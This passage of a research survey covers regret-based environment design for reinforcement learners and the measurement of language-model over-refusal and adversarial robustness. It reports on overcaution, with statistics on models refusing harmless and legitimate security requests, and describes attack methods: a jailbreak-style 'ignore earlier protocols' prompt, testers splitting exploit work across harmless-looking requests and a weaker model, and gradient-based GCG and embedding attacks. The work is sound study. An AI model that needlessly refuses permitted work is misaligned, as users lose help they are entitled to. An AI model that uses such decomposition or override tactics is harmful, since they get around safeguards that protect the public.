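In the main experiment, the adversary placed the learner, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. The learner could see only a small area in front of it. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on human-designed mazes that none had trained on. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners trained against an adversary that was rewarded when the learner failed. In a second difficult maze, the figures were 18% and 0%. Learners trained on random levels never solved either maze.

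Another PAIRED experiment used the simulated hopper, with an adversary that applied forces to its joints. Once it reached full strength, an adversary rewarded for making the hopper fail drove the hopper's reward to zero. PAIRED's adversary was equally strong but kept the task achievable, and the hopper trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

The method depends on finding some solvable levels early. In another version of the maze experiment, the adversary filled the grid square by square, with no limit on the number of blocks. The mazes its learners solved had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary with this much freedom builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would then score zero on nearly everything, leaving the adversary no signal for how to improve.

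### Replaying and editing levels

A trainer can avoid training an adversary by searching random levels for ones with high regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed a method of this kind called robust Prioritized Level Replay (robust PLR). It keeps a store of levels and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose at random whether to test a new level or replay a stored one.
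2. For a new level, let the learner attempt it without updating the policy, and estimate the regret.
3. For a stored level, train the learner on it and update the regret estimate.
4. Keep the levels with the highest estimates and discard the rest.

Jiang and colleagues prove that not training on the new levels helps at equilibrium, the point at which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. If the learner trains on replayed levels in a fraction $p$ of episodes and on random levels in the rest, its worst-case regret can exceed the lowest possible by up to $2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half the episodes on random levels, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels reduces the excess to zero.

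Regret estimates go out of date as the learner improves, so robust PLR also favors levels it has not replayed recently. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying each level as

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C,$$

where $P_S$ rises with the level's estimated regret, $P_C$ rises with the age of the estimate, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them.

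Random search becomes less effective as levels get more complex, because few random levels are both difficult and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, which edits levels the learner has already trained on. It makes a few random changes to a level, such as adding a block or moving the goal, then tests the result and stores it if the estimated regret is high. This relies on similar levels having similar regret. In the maze experiment, ACCEL started with empty rooms and built up to mazes with more blocks and longer routes than the other methods produced. Under one method of averaging, its learners solved nearly all the test mazes, compared with under 80% for robust PLR.

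### Repairing the learned adversary

Replay and editing came to outperform PAIRED, although PAIRED's adversary can in principle design levels to suit the learner. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traced PAIRED's poor results to two problems. The adversary often settled on a narrow range of designs before training ended, and the learner could fall behind the second agent and never catch up. In a car-racing game, the adversary found simple tracks that the second agent could drive and the learner couldn't. Those tracks kept producing regret, so the adversary kept building them. After 5 million training steps, the learner still couldn't drive simple round tracks.

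The adversary and both agents received a bonus for randomness, which keeps them exploring. The learner was also trained to copy the second agent's actions, and in some versions the second agent copied the learner too. The table shows the average success rate in 12 unseen mazes and the average score on 20 tracks based on Formula 1 circuits.

| Method | Mazes, after training with 25 blocks | Mazes, after training with up to 60 blocks | Racing score |
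|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| PAIRED with randomness bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| PAIRED with bonus, learner copies | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| PAIRED with bonus, both copy | 39% | 45% | 641 |
| Robust PLR | 64% | – | 531 |
| ACCEL | – | 61% | – |

The randomness bonus accounts for much of the improvement. The best copying arrangement differs between columns, so a trainer would have to find it by trial and error for each new task. Mediratta and colleagues also tuned their settings on three of the 12 mazes and three of the 20 tracks, which probably inflates the scores somewhat.

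ACCEL's 61% is well below the nearly perfect result its developers reported. Part of the difference may come from the test procedure. Mediratta and colleagues ran test episodes one after another, because running them in parallel favors short episodes. In a maze, the short episodes are the successful ones, since a lost agent keeps going until time runs out.

### Estimating regret

True regret depends on the best possible return, which is unknown for most levels. The accuracy of PAIRED's estimate therefore depends on how well its second agent performs. If that agent also averages 0.3 in the hard maze and never does better than the learner, the estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues worried that a second agent that stopped improving would limit how complex the levels could become. They tried using whichever agent in a small group was currently best,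 but this worked less well than a fixed second agent.

Robust PLR and ACCEL estimate regret without a second agent. One common estimate is the highest return the learner has achieved on a level minus the return its value function predicts. Both parts can be wrong. If the learner has never solved a level, its highest return is zero and the level looks impossible. If it always earns 0.9 on an easy level but the value function predicts 0.5, the level appears to have a regret of 0.4.

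*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that this second error is common. In a simulated robot-navigation task, the usual estimates tracked the learner's success rate rather than its regret, and robust PLR and ACCEL mostly stored levels the learner could already solve. When ACCEL used the estimate just described, the learner's average success rate on stored levels was 97%, so most of the replay taught it very little.

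Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by learnability instead:

$$\text{learnability}=p\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts in which the learner solves the level. Learnability is zero for levels that the learner always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%. The impossible and easy mazes score 0, and the hard maze, which the learner solves in three of eight attempts, scores 0.23. The calculation doesn't need a second agent or a value function.

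Sampling for Learnability measures $p$ directly. In the single-robot version of the navigation task, the trainer tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels, trains on the 100 with the highest learnability for 50 updates, and then repeats the search. The chosen levels had an average success rate of 59%.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained learner on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked out the ones where it did worst, and tested it on those again. The second test matters because a learner could do badly on some levels just by chance. Sampling for Learnability did better on these levels than domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL, although all the methods did about equally well on average across all the levels.

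An idealized version of regret did just as well in the single-robot task. It scored each level by $1-p$ and included only levels the researchers knew were solvable. Maximizing regret therefore seems to be a sound aim, and the estimates of regret are at fault. Without the solvability check, the same score performed poorly because impossible levels got the highest values.

Learnability applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, and testing thousands of levels is practical only when the simulator is fast. Like robust PLR, learnability relies on random generation to produce useful levels.

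### When regret can't fall any further

Even a perfect estimate of regret can mislead the adversary. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the learner earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The learner can only guess, so it averages 0. An agent that knew which maze it was in would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and no training can lower it.

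Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes worth up to 0.9. Regret on these mazes is never more than 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes and the learner gets almost no practice at anything else. The learner's policy still has the lowest possible worst-case regret, because guessing is the best it can do in the T-mazes. Scoring mazes by learnability doesn't obviously avoid this problem, since a learner that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives each T-maze the maximum score of 0.25.

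Beukman and colleagues' method, ReMiDi, trains the learner in rounds. The first round is ordinary regret-based training. In later rounds, the adversary may choose only levels that the learner can tell apart from those already used, and training changes the learner's behavior only in situations that could not have come up in an earlier round. At equilibrium, each round keeps the regret on earlier levels the same and either lowers or maintains the worst-case regret on the remaining levels.

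In one test, a learner had to pull the correct lever out of 64. The adversary could hide the answer, which also multiplied the reward by ten. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is never more than 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on tasks with the answer hidden, and its learner did badly even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's learner was always right when it could see the answer, and it did no worse than Robust PLR's learner when it couldn't.

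Four simulated robots showed the same pattern. In some levels the task was to walk, and in others the robot was rewarded or punished for an arbitrary action it could not identify. When tested on undisturbed walking, the ant scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after training with robust PLR. The half-cheetah scored 321 and −19, respectively. Under the earlier distinction between caution and lost ability, the robots trained with robust PLR look more like they never learned to walk than like they became cautious.

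Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and note that it has rarely caused problems in standard benchmarks. Inaccurate regret estimates may have hidden the problem, in which case better estimates would make it more common. ReMiDi also requires computing which situations could have arisen on earlier levels, which is easy in small test environments but often impractical elsewhere.

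### Rare levels and mistaken goals

A regret-based adversary can also expose a learner that has picked up the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as looking for the cheese.

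If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training on random levels may stop before correcting such a small loss. But the regret on those rare levels can be close to 1, so an adversary rewarded for regret will choose them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

With random levels, the mouse learned the right goal only when about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for every level, it succeeded in all three environments even if only one level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

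Its success depended on those exact values. In a more complex task with keys and chests, ACCEL with an ordinary estimate did worse than random levels. High returns were hard to reach by chance on the informative levels, so the highest return seen was a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The adversary must also be able to find informative levels. If the random generator never produces one, robust PLR has none to replay, and ACCEL can help only if its edits can create one.

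### Does rewarding regret reduce over-caution?

Rewarding the adversary for regret removes impossible tasks as a cause of lost performance. It also penalizes caution, which the ordinary minimax objective doesn't do. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two possible conditions. One policy scores 0 in both, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The minimax objective selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. Minimizing the worst-case regret selects the second policy, because its regret is never more than 1, while the first policy's regret is 100 in the first condition.

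But regret takes no account of how often each condition occurs. For the delivery robot, whose direct route returns 10 or 0 and whose detour returns 6, taking the detour has a regret of 4 when the direct route is clear, and taking the direct route has a regret of 6 when it is blocked. If the robot takes the direct route with probability $q$, its regret is

$$4(1-q)\ \text{when clear}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6q\ \text{when blocked}.$$

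The larger of the two regrets is smallest at $q=0.4$, where both equal 2.4. A robot trained to minimize its worst-case regret therefore takes the detour 60% of the time, however rare attacks are. If attacks occur in 1% of episodes, its average return is 7.56. Always taking the detour would return 6 and always taking the direct route would return 9.9, so rewarding the adversary for regret recovers only 40% of the return lost to excessive caution.

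At equilibrium, the adversary blocks the direct route in 40% of episodes, which is the robot's break-even point. The adversary also attacks at the break-even rate in any equilibrium where a learner chooses between one risky and one cautious action. With $L$ and $G$ as in the break-even rule, the adversary attacks in a fraction $L/(L+G)$ of episodes, and the learner is cautious with probability $G/(L+G)$.

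The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this point. Rutherford and colleagues tested their learners on easier levels with fewer obstacles, which is close to a test of ordinary performance. In the maze environment, all the methods did about equally well, so choosing difficult levels for training did not visibly hurt performance compared with choosing random ones. But an agent in a maze has little reason to be cautious, because standing still earns nothing. A clearer test would use tasks with a safe but less rewarding option and count how often the learner took it when no threat was present.

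To remove the rest of the delivery robot's over-caution, the trainer has to train it on the real frequency of attacks. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* addresses this problem for conditions the learner can't observe. As Beukman and colleagues describe the method, the adversary still chooses the levels, but the learner trains on simulated outcomes in which the hidden conditions follow their true distribution. The delivery robot would then find the direct route blocked 1% of the time, however often the adversary chose to block it. The trainer would still need to forecast that rate well.

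## How is needless refusal measured, and does it come with robustness?

Researchers can measure needless refusal by counting how often a language model refuses harmless requests. Models seldom refuse ordinary requests, so the tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Three sets of harmless prompts

Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless prompt can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word that has both a harmful and an innocent meaning, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others place violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or ask for a fictional character's password. Another 200 prompts differ from these by a few words but are clearly harmful, and they show whether a model answers everything.

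A poor XSTest score on one kind of prompt identifies a specific weakness. For example, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in games, sports and other safe contexts. A good score proves less, because the model may still refuse safe prompts with wording that XSTest leaves out. The test has also become easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all 250 prompts properly.

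Cui and colleagues automated the prompt writing for OR-Bench to get more prompts and harder ones. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, and 80,000 remained after this filtering.

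In a check against experts, the vote approved 16% of the harmful prompts. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the approved ones would also be harmful. A model with perfect judgment would refuse those, so a score of zero isn't necessarily ideal.

OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. The hard subset is good for ranking models, but it greatly overstates how often users encounter needless refusals.

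WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), includes harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Its developers found about 5,700 kinds of jailbreak tactic in real chatbot conversations and had language models work them into harmless requests. One example is a question about why left-handed people might face bias at work, preceded by instructions to ignore earlier protocols and use coded language. The training set has 78,706 of these harmless prompts, and the test set has 250, along with 2,000 real jailbreaks.

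### What counts as a refusal

Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, such as a reply that condemns killing and then suggests ways to kill time at an airport. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, they counted 38% full refusals and 21.6% partial ones. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" flagged 48.4% of replies as refusals. GPT-4, used as a judge, classified 30.4% as full refusals and 5.6% as partial.

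All three methods ranked the models in the same order, but their figures aren't interchangeable. The phrase search counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry". OR-Bench uses a phrase search for its 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 for its smaller sets, and WildJailbreak uses GPT-4. A score is therefore the share of replies to one set of prompts that one judge counted as refusals, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

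### Why attack success isn't enough

Suppose that three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success rate | Benign compliance | Harmful refused minus harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Refuses half of all prompts at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Tells most of them apart | 2% | 97% | 95 points |

The model that refuses everything has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but the last column shows that it is no better at recognizing harm than a model that refuses at random.

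*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that a model whose safety training contained only harmful prompts let 0.2% of jailbreaks succeed but refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. When the training also included harmless prompts, 1.7% of jailbreaks succeeded and needless refusals fell to 1.6%. On XSTest, needless refusals fell only from 10.0% to 8.8%, so a trainer who relied on it would have missed most of the problem.

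### Do models that refuse more also resist more?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights on OR-Bench, XSTest and two other datasets. Another language model sorted the replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. On OR-Bench, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated ($r=-0.032$). If models that refused more safe requests consistently complied with fewer harmful ones, the correlation would be strongly negative.

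| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their full results include a rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Airavata, an Indian model, refused harmless prompts most often but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can have a low rate of one failure without a high rate of the other.

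The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation recalculated from the published results is about −0.4, a moderate trade-off, though 20 models are too few to rule out chance. Airavata refused only 1.56% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so its behavior seems erratic rather than consistently cautious.

Measurement error may also hide a relationship, since noise usually pulls a correlation toward zero. Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the scoring with a second judge. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but the rates they assigned for harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356, mainly because they disagreed about partial or heavily qualified help.

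Cui and colleagues found a much closer link, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones across 32 older models. They used OR-Bench's hard subset, which spreads models further apart. Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of those prompts, compared with 11.12% of the OR-Bench prompts in the newer audit. The audit also tested a different set of models, including several small regional ones that did badly on both measures.

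### One model under more pressure

Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero across models wouldn't show that a trainer can put more pressure on one model without causing needless refusals, because models differ in skill as well as in training pressure.

In a hypothetical example, a weak model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and answers 20% of harmful ones after light safety training. After heavy training, it refuses 15% of harmless prompts and answers 10% of harmful ones. A stronger model's rates are 1% and 10% after light training, and 5% and 2% after heavy training. Heavy training makes both models more robust, but it also makes them refuse more harmless prompts. An audit that compares only the heavily trained weak model with the lightly trained strong one would miss this trade-off, because both answer 10% of harmful prompts, while the weak model refuses 15% of harmless ones and the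 strong model refuses 1%.

A better experiment varies the pressure on a single model. Researchers have done a rough version of this by adding a system prompt that stresses safety. In the table, the XSTest rows count only full refusals. The last column applies the break-even rule, which treats a harmful answer as no worse than a needless refusal.

| Model and test | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful share above which the prompt pays |
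|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, XSTest | 23.5% → 87.5% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 12% |
| Mistral Large, OR-Bench | Up about 20 points | Up about 10 points | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OR-Bench | Up about 35 points | Up about 55 points | 61% |
| Llama 2 70B, XSTest | 97.5% → 99.5% | 14% → 38% | 92% |

All four models refused more harmful and harmless prompts, but the trade-off differed greatly between models. Llama 2 gained almost nothing because it already refused every harmful prompt at least partly. The shares in the last column are too high for most real services, where a harmful answer usually does more damage than a refusal and few harmless requests look suspicious. These results also come from a system prompt rather than training, and the harmful prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the table doesn't show what a particular training method will do.

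### Refusals of legitimate security work

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real requests from a US competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall, but 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware.

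Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests that stated authorization, for example by mentioning the defending team or the competition, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the refusal rate for all requests that had originally stated authorization fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, which often contain false ones.

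The exact figures may be unreliable for two reasons. The requests with and without keywords were different requests, not two wordings of the same one, so the keyword requests may also have been more sensitive. Only the refused requests were rewritten, so chance variation could lower the refusal rate but not raise it.

A bigger problem is that the automatic judge counted any reply containing phrases such as "potentially malicious" as a refusal, though a helpful answer about a payload could easily contain those words. In a sample of 200 replies, it labeled 50% as refusals, while human readers labeled 35%. Some of the apparent keyword effect may therefore come from the judge.

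Keywords also explain only a small part of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 5% of the requests contained a keyword, and that those requests accounted for roughly one in eight refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier using keywords and statements of authorization scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted more to general similarity to harmful requests than to particular words.

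The study measures the harm done by the refusals, but it can't show how many attacks the same caution would have stopped, because nobody in the sample was an attacker.

### Frontier models in 2026

Developers now report very low over-refusal on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmless and harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each pair of figures gives the result with no system prompt, then with claude.ai's standard system prompt.

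| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% / 0.34% | 94.67% / 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% / 0.47% | 96.34% / 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% / 1.54% | 96.67% / 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% / 0.59% | 96.94% / 99.54% |

The system prompt still increases both needless refusals and safe handling, but the trade-off is much better than it was for the older models. For Fable 5.1, the prompt reduces total errors once about 7% of requests are harmful, if needless refusals and unsafe responses count equally. The trade-off is sharper in some specialized work. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

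These figures are for the model without the separate classifiers that block requests in the finished product, and those classifiers can change the result completely. The article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers at Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded the service switching to an older model on about 8% of its tasks. Anthropic expects fewer mistaken blocks from Fable 5.1, but has kept what it calls "a wider safety margin" because the model is better at cyberattacks.

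OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that the model refuses needlessly less often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and handles harmful requests more safely, but it shows the comparison only as a chart. OpenAI also trained the model to apply a stricter boundary to users its systems flag as high-risk. Flagging is meant to give the model the advance warning that the delivery robot lacked, and how well it works depends on how often the flags are right.

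### Testing with attacks that adapt

A fixed list of attacks can make a newly trained model look more robust than it is. If the training attacks resemble the list, the model may have learned little more than how to recognize those prompts. A list can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 scored lower on its fixed test because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

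Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a model withstands 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, because $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, and an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often.

OpenAI partly addresses this by generating half of its fixed prompts with an attacker model not used in training. In a separate test, attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. GPT-6 Astra also improved on its predecessors in this test. Because the attackers were quite different from those used in training, this is better evidence of general robustness than a score on known jailbreaks.

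Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker sees which requests the safeguards block and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It succeeds only if it completes a concrete task, such as encrypting a victim's files, so a reply that merely sounds dangerous doesn't count.

Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. They never got a working exploit from it alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Blocking all requests like these would also block programmers who send similar ones for ordinary reasons. A robustness test therefore needs a matching test of harmless requests, run on the same model version with the same safeguards.

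Developers should also adapt the harmless prompts to the model they are testing. The hard subset of OR-Bench consists of prompts that models refused in 2024, and a newer model may refuse different ones. Cui and colleagues mention PHTest, a method that generates harmless but suspicious-looking prompts for a specific model. A developer who searches hard for new jailbreaks but checks refusals against an old list will find more jailbreaks than needless refusals, and may then train the model to be too cautious.

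### How good is the analogy with over-caution?

Over-refusal and a robot's over-caution may have a similar cause. Much as the shoved robot learns to avoid walking, a language model can learn to treat "kill" as dangerous if the word appears mostly in harmful training prompts. Röttger and colleagues think this kind of overfitting probably explains the failures on XSTest, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data.

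A model can also learn to treat a topic as a sign of danger. Al Hasan and Biswas describe how Llama-3-8B refused a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, treating the message as possible discrimination. The remedy for a learned association like this resembles the one for robots, which is including enough safe cases in training that the topic no longer predicts danger.

Other refusals have no equivalent in the robot's training. Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a model can pick up the raters' caution even without an adversary. Developers also deliberately write rules that forbid some harmless uses. Anthropic blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for them. Röttger and colleagues suggest that refusing some harmless requests about violence in fiction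 may be worthwhile if it prevents an easy jailbreak.

Changing the pressure schedule won't remove a refusal that a written rule requires. Whether the rule is too cautious depends on how its benefits compare with its drawbacks. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that developers' training goals influence refusals more than model size does, because refusal rates stay similar within a model family. Their evidence is thin. On a hate speech dataset, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, but Llama-3-8B, released between them, refused 17.08%.

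A refusal is also easier to observe than what a robot loses by standing still. Anyone can read the refusal, and two judges from different developers agreed closely on how often refusals occurred. Measuring the robot's loss requires knowing how much a bolder robot would have earned in the same conditions.

Counting refusals misses some of a language model's caution, because a model can avoid refusing and still give an answer too vague to use. Cui and colleagues warn that a simple division between refusing and complying misses such answers, and the falling refusal rates in system cards don't show how common they are. Measuring the full loss of usefulness would require checking whether each answer solved the user's problem, which is much harder than searching for phrases like "I can't help with that".

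## What does training on generated attacks do to a language model's refusals?

Developers can generate attacks on a language model by searching for text that defeats it or by using its gradients, without training a second model as the attacker. Training the model on these attacks makes attacks succeed much less often, but in nearly every experiment it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

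Most of these methods use a loss with three terms. A "toward" term raises the probability of a safe reply to an attacked prompt, and an "away" term lowers the probability of a harmful one. A model that refuses everything satisfies both, so the third term has to protect helpful behavior, usually by training on ordinary prompts.

### R2D2 and its changing pool of attacks

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) in 2024 as part of the HarmBench test framework. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial text attached. While the model trains, it updates that text using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method guided by the model's gradients.

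Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, used R2D2 to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 500 steps. The pool held 180 attacks. The trainer improved eight of them at each step, so an attack waited about 22 steps on average between updates. Every 50 steps, the trainer also reset a fifth of the pool. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}.$$

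The clean term trains on everyday conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The toward term is the negative log-probability of a fixed refusal. The away term is $-\log(1-p)$ for each token of the harmful answer, where $p$ is the token's probability.

Lan and colleagues tested the model at several points in training with the same set of precomputed attacks. They then computed new GCG attacks against three of these versions. They also had people rate the model's answers to 60 harmless requests.

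| Training step | Fixed attacks that succeed | New attacks that succeed | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless requests answered well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | – | 100% | – |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At step 50, the model resisted every attack but was useless. By step 500, it refused far fewer safe prompts, but most new attacks succeeded. The loss weights stayed the same throughout, so the change didn't come from a planned reduction in pressure. The model's behavior therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

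Some of the early failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than caution, because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. When Lan and colleagues suppressed the refusals at step 50 by editing the model's activations, every reply was empty or nonsensical, though the edit itself could have damaged the replies. R2D2 clearly caused the refusals, since a model given ordinary fine-tuning for the same 50 steps refused only 6.4% of the XSTest prompts.

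Lan and colleagues also looked for the internal signal that controls refusal. At many places in the network, they subtracted the model's average activations on safe prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, which gives a direction in activation space. They then chose the direction that best controlled refusal and could be removed with little change to the model's predictions on safe prompts. The best direction was in a late layer up to step 100 and in the first layer by step 250.

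At step 500, removing a three-dimensional subspace of these directions reduced the success of the fixed attacks from 25.0% to zero. It also raised refusal of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut the share of harmless requests answered well from 25.0% to 3.3%. The same small set of activations therefore affected both robustness and needless refusal. The signal occupied close to one dimension throughout training, so there was no sign that R2D2 had built several independent ways to refuse. Lan and colleagues studied only one model and one training run, so other models may behave differently.

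### Attacks on embeddings and activations

GCG is slow because text consists of separate tokens, and the search has to test many substitutions. Before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, alter those numbers directly:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta_k)\right)$$

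Here $x$ is the embedded prompt, $\delta_k$ is the change after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat y$ is a harmful answer. Each step moves every number in the embedded prompt in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps and cap the change to each token at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size.

The altered embeddings generally don't match any real text, so a user couldn't type the attack. Training on them still made models more resistant to text attacks, with about 1/299 of R2D2's computation. For a refusal $y$ and an ordinary prompt $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$, the loss for continuous adversarial training (CAT) is

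$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The away term falls without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cutoffs to the toward and away terms so that training doesn't push either too far. They also tried R2D2's version of the away term, but couldn't find settings that made the model robust while keeping it useful.

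A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary prompts. It minimizes $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

and $\theta_0$ is the model before training. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer to the refusal. The loss is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, so it penalizes any further shift toward refusal.

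Xhonneux and colleagues also found that earlier tests had missed many of R2D2's refusals because testers used the chat template, the markers that set off a user's message, when they measured safety but not when they measured ability. With the template, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in training. Models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer of them.

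Latent adversarial training changes the activations deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because activations represent more abstract features than the input does. Their adversary perturbs four layers at once, within a size limit, to make a harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely. The model then trains on the opposite goal with the perturbation in place. A separate term protects its behavior on ordinary, unattacked prompts:

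$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The KL term penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions. CAT's last term instead trains the model to reproduce the answers in a dataset, which can degrade a good model if the dataset's answers are worse than its own. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL term.

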